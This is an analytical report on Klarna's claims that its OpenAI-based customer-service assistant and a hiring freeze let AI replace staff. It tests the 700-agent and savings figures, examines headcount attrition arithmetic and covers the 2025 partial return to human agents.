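# Sebastian Siemiatkowski's claims that AI can replace Klarna's workers, and the later walk-back

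## Siemiatkowski, Klarna and its use of OpenAI's models

Sebastian Siemiatkowski is the co-founder and chief executive of Klarna, a Swedish bank and payments company best known for letting online shoppers "buy now, pay later". Since 2023 he has said that AI lets Klarna run with far fewer people, and that many office workers will lose their jobs to it. In May 2025 he also said that focusing too much on cost had lowered the quality of Klarna's customer service, and the company began recruiting human agents again.

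### The business

Siemiatkowski started Klarna in Stockholm in 2005 with Niklas Adalberth and Victor Jacobsson, according to Banking Dive's report on the company's stock-market filing. He is the only one of the three still running it. Contrary Research reports that Jacobsson, the finance chief, left in 2012, and Adalberth left in 2015, the year Klarna entered the United States. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence helps Klarna double revenues with half the staff* reports that in 2017 the Swedish financial regulator gave Klarna a banking licence valid across the European Union.

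Klarna's basic product is a small, short-term loan. When a shopper chooses Klarna instead of a card at an online checkout, Klarna immediately decides whether to accept, based on factors such as the size of the purchase and the shopper's repayment history. If it accepts, it pays the shop right away, minus a fee, and the shopper owes Klarna instead. Dautner (2026), in *Klarna is an Amex-style brand, CEO says*, describes the usual plans. With "pay in 4", the shopper pays in four equal instalments, such as four payments of $30 for a $120 pair of shoes. With "pay in 30 days", the full price is due after a month. Neither plan normally charges interest if the shopper pays on time, though Klarna may charge a late fee where the law allows it. Klarna also offers longer loans for more expensive purchases, and these can carry interest.

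Shops provide most of Klarna's income. They pay its fees because they expect more shoppers to complete a purchase, and to spend more, if they can pay later. Klarna's *Annual Report 2025*, which covers the Swedish holding company that owns the bank, shows 22.0 billion kronor of commission income for the year, mainly from merchants' fees, and 9.2 billion kronor of interest income. Klarna also sells advertising to these merchants, and Banking Dive reports that this business grew from $13 million in 2020 to $180 million in 2024.

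Klarna's loans last about 40 days on average, so it can lend the same money many times a year, but its margins are thin. In 2025 the holding company took in 28.1 billion kronor of net operating income. Running costs used up 20.7 billion and bad loans another 7.9 billion, which left a pre-tax loss of about half a billion. A company trying to turn that loss into a profit will look closely at its running costs, many of which are for staff.

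### Who answers the customers

The lender Klarna counted 118 million active consumers and 966,000 merchants at the end of 2025. Contrary Research's figures for early 2024 imply about 3.5 million customer-service chats a month.

Klarna explained in its stock-market filing, in a passage reproduced in PYMNTS's *Klarna IPO Spotlights App as the Center of an Expanding Pay-Later Ecosystem*, that it issues, funds, processes and settles the whole payment itself and keeps a direct relationship with the shopper. This is good for its advertising business, but it also adds to its workload, because customers are likely to complain to Klarna as well as to the shop when something goes wrong with an order.

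The worst cases are disputes, which Siemiatkowski explained in a 2024 Sequoia Capital podcast, *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*. When a customer says a parcel never came and the merchant says it went out, Klarna has to act as a "small mini court", collecting evidence from both and deciding who is right and who bears the cost. Each case took many emails, and a constant backlog kept customers waiting for an answer about their money. Customer service and operations together cost Klarna $287 million in 2022, according to the financial technology newsletter Fintech Takes.

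Klarna does not employ most of its customer service agents. Siemiatkowski said in the same podcast that it used contracting firms, which together employ hundreds of thousands of people and serve many other companies. The contractors pay these outsourced agents, who are not counted in Klarna's headcount. Klarna can therefore use far fewer agents without reducing its headcount, and the contractors can assign the same people to other clients. Siemiatkowski said that nobody had lost a job because of the chatbot "as far as I know", but the contractors would know better than he would.

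People arguing about Klarna often confuse a few terms from personnel management. A full-time equivalent is the amount of work one full-time person does, so two agents who each work half the week make one. In February 2024, Klarna announced that its chatbot did the work of 700 full-time agents. That figure measures work and doesn't mean that Klarna dismissed 700 people.

Klarna adopted a hiring freeze in late 2023. A hiring freeze is a policy of not recruiting, usually with exceptions; a company might still hire engineers, for example. Under a freeze, the company does little or no backfilling, which means hiring someone to fill the post of a person who left. Its staff shrinks through natural attrition, as people leave by choice and are not replaced, so it can get much smaller without laying anybody off. How fast it shrinks depends on how many people choose to leave, which is a separate matter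 from how much of their work a machine can do.

### Before ChatGPT

Klarna was in trouble before it had much generative AI. Investors valued the company at $45.6 billion in a 2021 funding round and at $6.7 billion in the next one, in 2022, a fall of about 85 percent, according to *Klarna readies U.S. IPO with valuation recovering from plunge* (Daly, 2024). Daly attributes the fall to a rout in technology shares after the war in Ukraine began and interest rates jumped.

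The company was also losing a lot of money on its expansion in the United States. Siemiatkowski told Fortune that Klarna had been booking losses of $100 million "or even $250 million a month" before interest, tax and depreciation (Garfinkle, 2024, *Klarna's CEO embraced AI by telling OpenAI's Sam Altman*). The higher figure can only have held for short stretches, if it is right at all, because Klarna's net loss for the whole of 2023 was $244 million.

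Klarna laid off staff in 2022. Computer Weekly linked the job cuts to global economic shocks, and Garfinkle lists layoffs among the steps that returned Klarna to profit in November 2023. Generative AI cannot have been the reason for the layoffs, because Klarna announced them before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Klarna had 5,527 full-time employees at the end of 2022. Most later comparisons of its staff start from that figure, although Klarna was already cutting jobs by then.

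### The tie to OpenAI

On the Sequoia podcast, Siemiatkowski gave his account of how the partnership began. He saw people on Twitter recommending ChatGPT in November 2022, tried it, and was "blown away". After the Christmas holidays he decided that Klarna had to get close to OpenAI quickly, because he thought its chief executive, Sam Altman, would soon be impossible to meet. He got an introduction through the venture capital firm Sequoia, which held shares in both companies, and flew to San Francisco, pretending to have other business there. The meeting was meant to last two hours, but only thirty minutes were left when he arrived.

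Siemiatkowski told OpenAI that a regulated European bank would make a good test client. According to Garfinkle, he said, "I want Klarna to be your favorite guinea pig." OpenAI agreed, and the two companies set up a shared Slack channel, with Klarna getting early access to new models. In 2023, according to Contrary Research, Klarna became the first financial technology company with a ChatGPT plugin, an add-on connecting the chatbot to an outside service. That year it was also an early adopter of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version for companies, which it gave to employees for everyday work. Klarna later reported that 96 percent of its employees were using generative AI in some way by August 2024, which could include anything from tidying up an email to writing code all day.

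According to Siemiatkowski, the first big result came from handling disputes. One team used retrieval-augmented generation to build a tool that searched for the documents relevant to a case and gave them to the model, so that it worked from the evidence rather than from what it had learned in training. A human still made the decision. The team had a demonstration ready within two months, and about two months later it asked the rest of the company for more cases because the backlog was gone. Klarna then had the same team work on answering customers directly. That work became the AI assistant, the customer-service chatbot built on OpenAI's models, which Fortune (2024) reported was handling two-thirds of Klarna's service chats.

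This account comes from Siemiatkowski, Klarna's chief executive, in conversation with an investor that owned shares in both Klarna and OpenAI. Much of it is probably true, but nobody on the programme had much reason to ask how many of the disputes the tool had got wrong.

Siemiatkowski has a personal financial interest in OpenAI. He and his wife, Nina Siemiatkowski, founded the investment company Flat Capital in 2013 and listed it in 2021, and they control a majority of its votes. Jungstedt (2024), in *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski just added Elon Musk's SpaceX to his portfolio*, lists OpenAI among Flat Capital's holdings, along with Klarna itself, the design software company Figma and the delivery company Instabee. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy io, the hardware company of the designer Jony Ive, for $6.5 billion in shares. Flat Capital had bought shares in io six months earlier, and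 Bort (2025), in *Klarna CEO and Sutter Hill take victory lap after Jony Ive's OpenAI*, reports that they would turn into OpenAI shares.

When Siemiatkowski says that OpenAI's models do the work of hundreds of people, he is praising a supplier in which his family's investment company owns a stake. The stake is a reason to want figures from someone else, though it does not make his claim false, and his interest in Klarna is the more obvious motive.

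### The road to the stock market

Klarna was preparing to go public for most of the time Siemiatkowski was making these claims. In a February 2024 interview with Garfinkle, he said a listing was "not too far away" and predicted a new kind of company, the "AI tiger", with very high revenue per employee. Asked whether Klarna aspired to be one, he said, "Well, of course."

In May 2024 Klarna moved its parent company from Sweden to the United Kingdom. In October shareholders removed a director, Mikael Walther, after he and Jacobsson clashed repeatedly with Siemiatkowski and the chairman, Mike Moritz. In November Klarna submitted a confidential draft to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which allowed the regulator to review the company's papers before the public saw them. Analysts valued Klarna at about $14.6 billion at the time.

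Klarna filed publicly for its IPO on 14 March 2025, according to CX Network's *Klarna closer to IPO as AI and automation boost pays off*. The filing showed a profit of $21 million for 2024 on revenue of $2.8 billion. It also presented AI to investors as a main reason Klarna could grow with fewer employees.

Klarna listed in New York on 10 September 2025 at $40 a share. The company sold 5 million new shares, raising $169 million after costs. Existing shareholders sold another 29 million, worth nearly $1.2 billion at the offer price.

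Investors who bought Klarna shares at $40 had lost about 60 percent by early June 2026, as Dautner noted. On 18 August the shares fell by as much as 22 percent, from $19.51 to between $15 and $16, after Klarna cut its forecast for the year. Faridi (2026), in *BNPL Fintech Klarna Group's Shares Plunged Sharply On Updated Guidance*, calls the quarter's results otherwise solid and attributes the drop mainly to the weaker outlook. Klarna also announced that day that its finance and marketing chiefs would leave, according to Pizzolato (2026), in *Klarna announces exec departures, lowers outlook*.

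Klarna's share price had fallen to $12.80 by 28 September, when the investment company Chrysalis, a long-standing shareholder, sold the last of its stake for £34 million, according to Investment Week's *Chrysalis sells £34m Klarna stake as fintech's stock plummets* (2026). In mid-November, Stock World's market-data page *Klarna Aktie* listed the shares at €12.26 and the company's market value at just under $5 billion, below the valuation investors gave it at its 2022 low.

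That chart can't show whether the AI strategy worked. Investors in a lender care about bad loans, growth and forecasts, and a company could replace half its staff with software and still disappoint them on all three. Klarna's business has kept growing. Klarna (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $1,009 million, up 12 percent on the year before, with 122 million active consumers and a net loss of $65 million, $30 million smaller than a year earlier.

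It is easier to test Siemiatkowski's claims than to interpret Klarna's share price. He said Klarna's AI assistant does the work of 700 full-time agents as well as they did. He said Klarna could stop hiring and have AI do the work of people who leave. He also said AI can already do all the jobs that humans do, and that the loss of office work could cause a recession.

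## The customer-service assistant and the return of human agents

Klarna announced its AI assistant on 27 February 2024, a month after launching it worldwide. Klarna (2024) said that in that month the assistant held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time agents. It also reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, and that they resolved their issues in under 2 minutes, down from 11. Repeat inquiries reportedly fell by 25 percent, which Klarna took to mean that the assistant solved problems more accurately. The company expected the assistant to improve its 2024 profit by $40 million.

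Shares in Teleperformance, a large call-centre company, fell sharply after the announcement, according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025). But all the figures came from Klarna, and it published only the comparison for satisfaction, not the scores.

### What the assistant does

Customers reach the assistant through a chat window in Klarna's app, at any hour and in more than 35 languages. It can tell them what they owe and when their next payment is due, and Klarna said it also handles refunds, returns, cancellations, wrong invoices and disputes. Customers can ask for a human agent instead.

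On the Sequoia Capital podcast, Siemiatkowski said little about the assistant's design, which he considers a competitive advantage, but he explained the principle. He compared the model to an employee who turns up every morning having forgotten what Klarna is. Klarna therefore has to supply the relevant instructions every time, in enough detail for a stranger to follow. Some of Klarna's manuals were not good enough, and improving them helped the human agents too. So part of any improvement that customers noticed in 2024 came from better manuals, which Klarna could have written without a chatbot.

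Klarna also ran a sort of blind test by accident. Its rule was to always tell customers whether they were talking to a machine, but a bug hid this in a few thousand early conversations. Klarna later read the transcripts and, in Siemiatkowski's words, found the AI "doing a heck of a good job". That is better evidence than a staged demonstration, though Klarna was evaluating its own product.

Gergely Orosz, who writes The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, bought something through Klarna and tried the assistant for *Klarna's AI chatbot* (2024). He spent 15 minutes trying to get it to make things up and failed. This mattered for a bank because Air Canada had recently lost a case over a policy that its chatbot invented.

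The assistant avoided that mistake by finding the relevant passage in its documents and repeating it, sometimes word for word, with details of Orosz's order such as the price, the shop and the date. It did this in Hungarian, his native language, with grammar as good as a person's. When he strayed from shopping, it quickly passed him to a human agent, and he found that it also handed over anything much more complicated than a standard answer. The guardrails weren't perfect, since another user had gotten it to write computer code.

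Two companies that sell software in this field came to similar conclusions. Loris found that the assistant understood what users wanted much better than older chatbots, and that its answers looked like quotations from documentation. Yao, in *Testing Klarna's Chatbot with a Web Agent*, ran 20 simulated conversations and judged the assistant a competent guide to Klarna's policies, though it tended to overstate things in short exchanges. These are small tests, and none of the testers had a real dispute over money.

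Orosz concluded that the assistant replaced first-level support, the staff who answer common questions and pass the rest on to better-trained colleagues. He doubted that this was revolutionary. An engineer who had worked at Citibank told him that the bank automated 95 percent of its phone support requests around 2008 and closed a call centre of 7,000 people. Orosz thought Klarna could have automated its simplest questions years earlier, without a language model, but had never made it a priority. A later remark by Siemiatkowski gives this view some support. In early 2026, according to the trade publication CX Dive, he said that customers had often contacted Klarna to ask things like "Hey, did I pay Klarna?" A clearer screen in the app might have answered quite a few of those questions.

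### Testing the figure of 700

Klarna did not explain in its announcement how it had converted the number of chats into a number of agents, and it does not appear to have published a method since. Siemiatkowski came closest in an interview with CBS News, *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers* (2024), where he said Klarna had needed 3,000 outsourced agents on average and now needed "a little more than 2,000". On that account, 700 is the number of agents Klarna no longer needed from its contractors. He didn't say whether Klarna had counted them or estimated them from the number of chats.

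Readers can still check whether the figures are consistent. In May 2025, Siemiatkowski gave a second pair, saying that the assistant was handling 1.3 million "errands" a month, work previously done by about 800 people (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Klarna CEO*). The first two rows of the table below are Klarna's figures. The other rows are calculated from them, assuming 21 eight-hour working days a month.

| | February 2024 | May 2025 |
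|---|---|---|
| Conversations or errands a month | 2.3 million | 1.3 million |
| Equivalent full-time agents | 700 | about 800 |
| Chats per agent per month | 3,286 | 1,625 |
| Chats per agent per working day | 156 | 77 |
| Hours per day at 11 minutes each, one at a time | 29 | 14 |
| Chats an agent would have to run at once | 3.6 | 1.8 |

At 11 minutes each, 156 chats would take an agent about 29 hours a day, so the 11 minutes cannot all be the agent's working time. Siemiatkowski, who put the average at 14 minutes, explained on the Sequoia podcast that human agents keep several chats open, and each customer waits while the agent types to somebody else. An agent with three or four chats open all day could get through 156 of them, especially if many were one question with a one-line answer, so the figure of 700 is possible.

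The claim about speed is weaker. An agent who handles 156 chats in eight hours spends about three minutes on each, close to the assistant's two. Most of the other eight minutes must be waiting. Customers benefit from not having to wait, and Siemiatkowski called the instant reply the assistant's biggest advantage. But Klarna could also have shortened the wait by paying for more agents.

The assistant handled two-thirds of the chats but replaced less than a quarter of the 3,000 agents. Some of the remaining agents presumably answered phone calls and emails. The assistant probably also handled the easy chats, as Orosz's test would suggest.

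This makes the satisfaction figure hard to interpret. A customer who asks whether a payment went through, and hears at once that it did, is likely to leave happier than one who has spent three weeks arguing about a missing parcel, however good the agent. If the assistant mostly gets the first kind of customer, it could match the human agents' scores while doing a worse job on any given question. Customers also choose whether to use the assistant. Siemiatkowski said the most common reason for not using it was that customers typed "Agent" straight away, having learned from years of bad chatbots. A fair test would randomly assign similar questions to the assistant and to human agents, and Klarna has not described one.

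Orosz instead assumed that the 700 meant agents working at any given moment. He multiplied it by three for the shifts in a day and got 2,100 jobs, roughly two-thirds of 3,000. That would leave Klarna with only 900 agents, but Siemiatkowski told CBS that the company still needed more than 2,000.

For May 2025, Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of 800 agents, but at the 2024 ratio of chats to agents, its 1.3 million chats would be the work of about 400. Klarna may have a good reason for the difference. By then the assistant had taken on harder questions, which take people longer, such as why Klarna had turned a customer down for a service. Siemiatkowski said that it was "eating up into level-two support". The errands counted in 2025 may also be larger units than the conversations counted in 2024. Nobody outside Klarna can tell whether these reasons explain the difference without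 knowing how it calculated the figures.

Klarna also told Kantrowitz that the assistant handled two-thirds of chats, matched human agents on satisfaction, had 25 percent fewer repeat inquiries and took two minutes instead of eleven. These are the same figures Klarna gave for the assistant's first month. Klarna was probably reusing them, since all four are unlikely to have stayed the same for over a year while the assistant moved on to harder work.

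### What it saved

The $40 million was originally a forecast, which Siemiatkowski described to CBS as the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for its contractors in 2024 and what it now expected to pay them. In its stock-market filing, Klarna later reported a saving of $39 million for 2024 and said the assistant did the work of more than 800 full-time staff, according to the technology news site The Information. Martin Peers, a columnist there, called the savings "pitifully small" for a company with $2.9 billion of expenses.

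Peers is right that $39 million is only about 1.3 percent of the total, but much of a lender's spending, such as the cost of bad loans, is unrelated to customer service. The customer-service budget is a better comparison. Wayt (2024), in *Klarna's AI Savings*, reported that Klarna's spending on customer service and operations fell 14 percent, to $140 million, in the first nine months of 2024, while revenue grew 23 percent. That is a drop of about $23 million, or $30 million over a full year, when growth in business would normally have raised the cost. We can't tell from the accounts how much of the drop was due to the assistant, but they are consistent with a saving of roughly the size Klarna claimed.

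### The walk-back

Bloomberg published an interview with Siemiatkowski on 8 May 2025, which The Star reprinted. He said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in how Klarna organised its service, and that this had resulted in "lower quality". He said Klarna would now invest in human support, and he thought it critical to make clear to customers that "there will be always a human if you want".

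At the time of this promise, Klarna's recruitment was a pilot with only two agents, who worked remotely and logged in when it suited them. Siemiatkowski called it "an Uber type of setup". He hoped to attract students, people in rural areas and enthusiastic Klarna customers, and eventually to replace "the few thousand human agents" whom Klarna was outsourcing.

Much of the press took this as an admission that the chatbot had failed. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, wrote that Siemiatkowski had reversed himself after the AI approach lowered quality. He had blamed the focus on cost, which could mean the chatbot, the contractors or both, since Klarna had turned to both during its lean years. The pilot's design points mainly to the contractors, because the new agents were to replace outsourced people and Klarna announced no plan to take chats away from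 the assistant. Klarna had also never left customers with only the chatbot, since it still had those few thousand outsourced agents.

Klarna denied "reversing on AI". According to City AM's *Klarna's AI push takes centre stage ahead of IPO*, the company said it was rebuilding its technology to be "AI-first" and called the combination of chatbot and better human service a "dual-track approach". Siemiatkowski told Kantrowitz that the headlines were wrong and that the assistant was getting more work, but he conceded that he tends to say things will happen in three months when they will probably take three years.

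Klarna's reply describes the pilot accurately. But in the same month, Klarna was saying both that its service had got worse and that customers liked the assistant as much as its human agents. Both can be true only if the human agents had not set a very high standard. Matching them was not much of an achievement if, as the chief executive thinks, the service was too cheap.

There is little outside evidence on this. Tech.co's *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* mentions reports of dissatisfied customers and poor support but gives no figures. Comparing complaints to regulators from before and after February 2024 would be more useful than Klarna's satisfaction claim or further brief tests of the chatbot.

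### The 700 workers Klarna did not fire

In a popular version of the story, Klarna fired 700 workers, replaced them with AI and then wanted them back. This version was still circulating in August 2026, when Chum (2026) put it in the headline of *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* ("Klarna fired 700 workers"), an article on a Polish telecommunications site.

The mistake probably comes from a coincidence. Klarna announced in 2022 that it would lay off 10 percent of its staff, about 700 people according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Inside the Layoffs at Klarna*. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that the number was around 800, that none of them were customer-service agents, and that people had confused two separate events. Tech.co conflates them, writing that Klarna laid off about 700 employees in 2022 "to make way for the new technology". But those cuts came before ChatGPT, and for the 2025 pilot Klarna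 looked for new people and did not invite anyone back.

It is less clear what happened to the outsourced agents. By February 2026 Siemiatkowski had dropped his earlier qualifier, "as far as I know", and told a podcast that the agents had "just shifted" and "nobody lost their job", according to CX Dive. He may be right, but he cited no figures from the contractors.

### From pilot to "VIP" service

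Siemiatkowski soon described the change more appealingly. At the SXSW London festival in early June 2025, he presented human service as something for VIPs, according to Costa (2025), in *Klarna's AI Reality Check*. In September, on the eve of Klarna's listing, he again admitted a mistake, though a small one. "We probably over indexed a little bit on that," he said of cutting costs with AI, in Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025). He added that Klarna had been trying to correct course for six months, and that investors would look for growth and a good product and would not cheer small savings.

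Business Insider reported that month that Klarna had also been telling some employees that it no longer needed their roles and steering them into customer support through an internal "talent pool". The report relied on three current employees who spoke anonymously, according to Briefly's *Klarna is reassigning engineers and marketers to customer support*. The affected employees came from marketing, engineering, legal, operations and analytics, according to CX Today's *Klarna Redeploys Staff to Customer Service*, but Business Insider could not establish how many there were.

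The accounts of three anonymous employees are enough to show that Klarna made these reassignments, but not that it did so often. The reassignments would fit Siemiatkowski's wish for agents who know the company well. They could also be a way to reduce office staff without announcing layoffs just before going public, since an engineer who has to answer complaints all day may well resign.

In November 2025, Siemiatkowski told investors that the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved Klarna $60 million, according to CX Dive (2025). Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that Klarna had "overpivoted" on AI. The figure of 853 was 22 percent above the original 700, which is slow progress for 21 months in which language models improved enormously. Klarna's customer base also grew, from 93 million in May 2025 to 118 million at the end of that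 year, so some of the extra work may have come from more people asking the same questions.

The $60 million figure is harder to interpret because it could be a total since the launch or a yearly rate. If it is a total, Klarna saved $39 million in 2024 and only $21 million in most of 2025, so the savings slowed. If it is a yearly rate, savings grew by about half, and savings per agent-equivalent rose from less than $50,000 in 2024 to about $70,000, an increase that would need an explanation.

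In February 2026, Siemiatkowski said on the *20VC* podcast that satisfaction with the pilot's agents, whom Klarna had hired from among its own customers, was "through the roof", according to CX Dive. He compared customer service to furniture, saying that people came to value handmade chairs once factories could make cheap ones. In the same way, he said, AI would be the cheap service that everyone gets, while a human connection would be the "VIP experience". He still promised a person to everyone who wanted one, and he still planned to rely less on outsourcing in the long term.

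The pilot may well have been as successful as he said. People who know Klarna's app thoroughly and like the company should make good agents, and are unlikely to do worse than a contractor's agent handling four chats at once. But CX Dive's report of the interview gives no satisfaction score or count of the new agents. The count matters because a scheme that works with a few dozen enthusiasts might not work with the few thousand people Klarna would need to replace its contractors.

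The financial highlights Klarna published with its third-quarter results on 17 November 2026 covered sales, lending and customer numbers, with no newer figure for the customer-service assistant. On the same day, in *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026), Klarna announced a new product, also called the Klarna AI assistant. It is a personal assistant on WhatsApp and iMessage that finds and buys products for customers, and at the announcement people could only join a waiting list. It does a different job from the customer-service chatbot, so its success or failure will not be evidence about the 853 agents.

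## The hiring freeze and the halving of the staff

Klarna's customer-service agents mostly work for contractors, so the chatbot could do little to shrink Klarna's own staff. That staff still fell by about half, from 5,527 full-time employees at the end of 2022 to 2,795 at the end of 2025. Siemiatkowski says Klarna could stop hiring because AI was taking over the work of people who left. This claim is broader than the one about 700 agents, because it covers lawyers and marketers as well as people who answer simple questions about payments.

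### From a freeze to a target

Siemiatkowski made the freeze public in an interview with the Telegraph. "We're not currently hiring at all, apart from engineers," he said, according to The Next Web's *Klarna freezes hiring, citing AI 'productivity gains'* (2023). He said that with tools like ChatGPT, Klarna needed "fewer people to do the same thing", and he expected the company to shrink as people left, without layoffs. At this point the freeze sounded like an experiment. He said, "Let's not recruit now, let's see how this plays out."

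In August 2024, when Klarna had about 3,800 employees, Siemiatkowski told the Financial Times that people inside the company spoke "directionally about 2,000" as the size of a future workforce, with no deadline. Hogg (2024), in *Klarna has 1,800 employees it hopes AI will render obsolete*, reports that Klarna was mostly not replacing employees who left. The company denied that it was nudging people out by restricting promotions, stopping pay rises or putting more of them on performance plans.

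In December 2024 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg Television that Klarna had stopped hiring a year earlier and that its headcount had since fallen 22 percent to 3,500, according to Fortune's *Klarna stopped all hiring a year ago to replace workers with AI* (2024). In May 2025 he told CNBC that the company had shrunk 40 percent, from about 5,000 people to almost 3,000, though he called AI only one factor, PYMNTS reported. By November 2025 the headcount had fallen by half.

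In February 2026, Siemiatkowski set a date for the target, saying on the *20VC* podcast that he expected Klarna to have fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030, again without layoffs, according to Munis (2026), in *Klarna's CEO agrees with Dario Amodei*. He made an exception for employees who look after large business partners such as Nike and Shein, because he thinks a human connection will stay vital there.

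### The attrition sum

The table compares Klarna's reported headcount with what a hiring freeze alone would have produced. The counts for 2022 to 2024 come from Klarna's stock-market filing, as reported by Banking Dive, and the 2025 count comes from its annual report. The last column shows how many employees Klarna would have had if it had started with 5,527, lost 20 percent each year and hired no one.

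| End of year | Full-time employees | Change on the year | Calculated at 20% attrition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5,527 | | 5,527 |
| 2023 | 4,352 | −21% | 4,422 |
| 2024 | 3,422 | −21% | 3,537 |
| 2025 | 2,795 | −18% | 2,830 |

The 20 percent figure comes from Siemiatkowski himself, who told Bloomberg, "So people stay about five years - so 20% leave every year," as quoted in ITPro's *Klarna has stopped hiring amid its relentless AI efficiency drive*. The calculated headcount is always within 115 people of the actual one.

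So ordinary departures and very little hiring can explain the whole fall in headcount. A company without AI that stopped recruiting would have shrunk just as fast, at least until it had too few people to do the work. This also makes headcount a poor measure of what AI could do at Klarna. The staff shrank slightly more slowly in 2025 than in 2023, even though language models had become far better.

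According to Klarna's annual report, 740 employees left in 2025, 22 percent of the report's starting headcount of 3,367. If Klarna had hired nobody, it would have ended the year with about 2,630 people, or about 2,680 if we start from the 3,422 in the table. It had 2,795, so about 110 to 170 people must have joined, one for every four to seven who left.

The 740 total doesn't separate people who resigned from people Klarna pushed out. A rate of 22 percent is too close to the usual 20 for there to have been mass dismissals. Klarna could still have put some pressure on people to leave, such as through the reassignments to customer support that Business Insider reported that autumn.

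Staff numbers fell fastest among employees aged 30 or under, from 775 to 474 in 2025, a drop of 39 percent. The group aged 31 to 50 shrank by 13 percent. Some of the drop among younger employees came from people turning 31, but a company that is hiring would normally replace them with young recruits.

Klarna's management also shrank faster than the rest of its staff, from 1,032 people in leading positions at the end of 2024 to 732 a year later. That is a fall of 29 percent, compared with 14 percent for other staff. Resignations alone are unlikely to explain the difference. Klarna probably removed layers of management or took the title away from people who stayed, and a company can do either without a language model.

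### Why 2030 is a slow target

The same calculation makes the latest forecast look odd. Starting from 3,000 employees, a loss of 20 percent a year leaves 2,400 after one year and 1,920 after two. Starting from the 2,795 in its filing, Klarna would fall below 2,000 during 2027 and have about 900 employees left at the end of 2030 if it hired nobody.

To have just under 2,000 employees at the end of 2030, Klarna would have to shrink by 6 to 7 percent a year, about a third of its recent pace. For the decline to slow that much, either far fewer people must leave, which is possible if pay is good and other technology companies are not hiring, or Klarna must replace about two of every three who leave. If Siemiatkowski means the date seriously, he is forecasting something close to the end of the hiring freeze, though "fewer than 2,000" is an upper limit and Klarna could get there early.

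It is hard to tell which path Klarna was on in 2026 because its second-quarter release covers customers, merchants and costs but has no staff count (Klarna, 2026).

### Where the story starts

The size of the fall depends on the starting figure, which has varied. In December 2024 Siemiatkowski started from 4,500, and in May 2025 from about 5,000. Klarna usually starts from the 5,527 employees it had in late 2022, and Munis from "more than 7,000" in 2022. The falls from these figures to the 2,795 employees of December 2025 are 38, 44, 49 and 60 percent, respectively.

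The largest of these figures is the least useful for judging AI's effect on staffing. If Klarna had 7,000 employees at its peak in 2022, almost 1,500 had left by the end of that year, many in the layoffs announced that spring. So about a third of the fall from 7,000 came too early for ChatGPT to have caused it.

The fall in headcount during 2023 is harder to explain, and Klarna has given two accounts of it. In February 2024 a spokesperson told Fortune that AI adoption did not directly explain the 2023 drop, though it was now playing a part in recruitment (Hogg, 2024, *Klarna froze hiring because of AI*). A year later, in the stock-market filing, Klarna attributed the reduction to a strategic decision to cut headcount, "leveraging AI in our business and focusing on what really matters to our mission". Banking Dive's report of the filing applies this explanation to both 2023 and 2024.

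The spokesperson's account is more believable. Klarna had announced its chatbot the day before and would have gained from crediting AI. The freeze became public only in December 2023, after most of that year's fall in headcount. The filing's phrase "focusing on what really matters" is also vague enough that it could describe closing projects that had nothing to do with AI.

If the spokesperson was right, a fair baseline is the 4,352 employees Klarna had at the end of 2023. Over the next two years, the staff shrank by 1,557 people, or 36 percent. That is still a large drop, and it is the most that anyone should attribute to a policy of letting AI do the work of employees who left.

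### Had Klarna really stopped hiring?

Siemiatkowski tended to leave out the exception for engineers when he later described the hiring freeze. "We've stopped hiring in the last six months," he told CBS News in 2024, and in December he told Bloomberg that the freeze had lasted the whole year.

Two days after the Bloomberg interview, TechCrunch reported that Klarna was advertising more than 50 jobs around the world, according to a summary in Best of AI's *Klarna's CEO says it stopped hiring thanks to AI* (2024). Klarna had also filled posts in policy, software engineering and global partnerships during the supposed freeze. The company replied that it was backfilling "essential roles", as quoted in Inshorts' *Klarna stops hiring humans as 'AI can do all work'*.

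Klarna's reply is reasonable, but it concedes that the company was still hiring for essential roles, and jobs in policy and partnerships are not engineering jobs. Still, 50 vacancies are few for a company that loses about 700 people a year, and the 110 to 170 people who joined in 2025 suggest a similarly low rate of hiring. Klarna could accurately have said that it replaces about one leaver in five, which would still have been striking.

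### Did AI make it possible?

Klarna's shrinking staff can be explained without AI, but it is harder to explain how the company kept growing at the same time. Sceptics suspect that Siemiatkowski credits AI to help Klarna's stock market listing. Klarna submitted its draft listing papers in November 2024, a month before he told Bloomberg that hiring had stopped, and a lender that looks like an AI company may sell its shares at a better price. Hogg warned in August 2024 that Siemiatkowski would be making every public comment with the listing in mind, and TechCrunch raised the same suspicion.

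This is a good reason to distrust his explanation, but it doesn't change the results. Computer Weekly reported that Klarna's revenue rose from $433 million in the third quarter of 2022 to $903 million in the same quarter of 2025, an increase of 108 percent. Operating expenses rose by 2 percent over the same period, according to Payment Expert's *Klarna posts record sales but slips back into loss* (2025). In February, Klarna (2026) reported that revenue had risen 104 percent since the fourth quarter of 2022, while operating expenses had fallen 8 percent.

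AI plausibly helped half as many people run a business twice the size, since Klarna gave its employees ChatGPT Enterprise early and trains them to use coding assistants. Employees normally have little to gain from automating their own jobs, so Siemiatkowski promised that they would see some of the savings in their pay. He told Bloomberg that they were "just rallying" to use AI, Fortune reported.

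In the same interview, however, he said that about 200 people at Klarna, or about 6 percent of the staff, were using AI for their core work. By then, the headcount had already fallen by 1,000 in a year. It isn't clear what he counted as core work, and the rest of the staff were using AI in lighter ways. But it is hard to see how this level of AI use could have absorbed all the work of the 1,000 people who had left so soon.

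The customer-service chatbot can't account for the rest of the reduction either. Computer Weekly wrote that Klarna had gradually replaced half of its staff with AI, and cited the chatbot's 853 full-time equivalents. But that figure refers to outsourced agents, who were never in Klarna's headcount. Even if they had been, 853 is less than a third of the 2,732 employees Klarna lost between 2022 and 2025.

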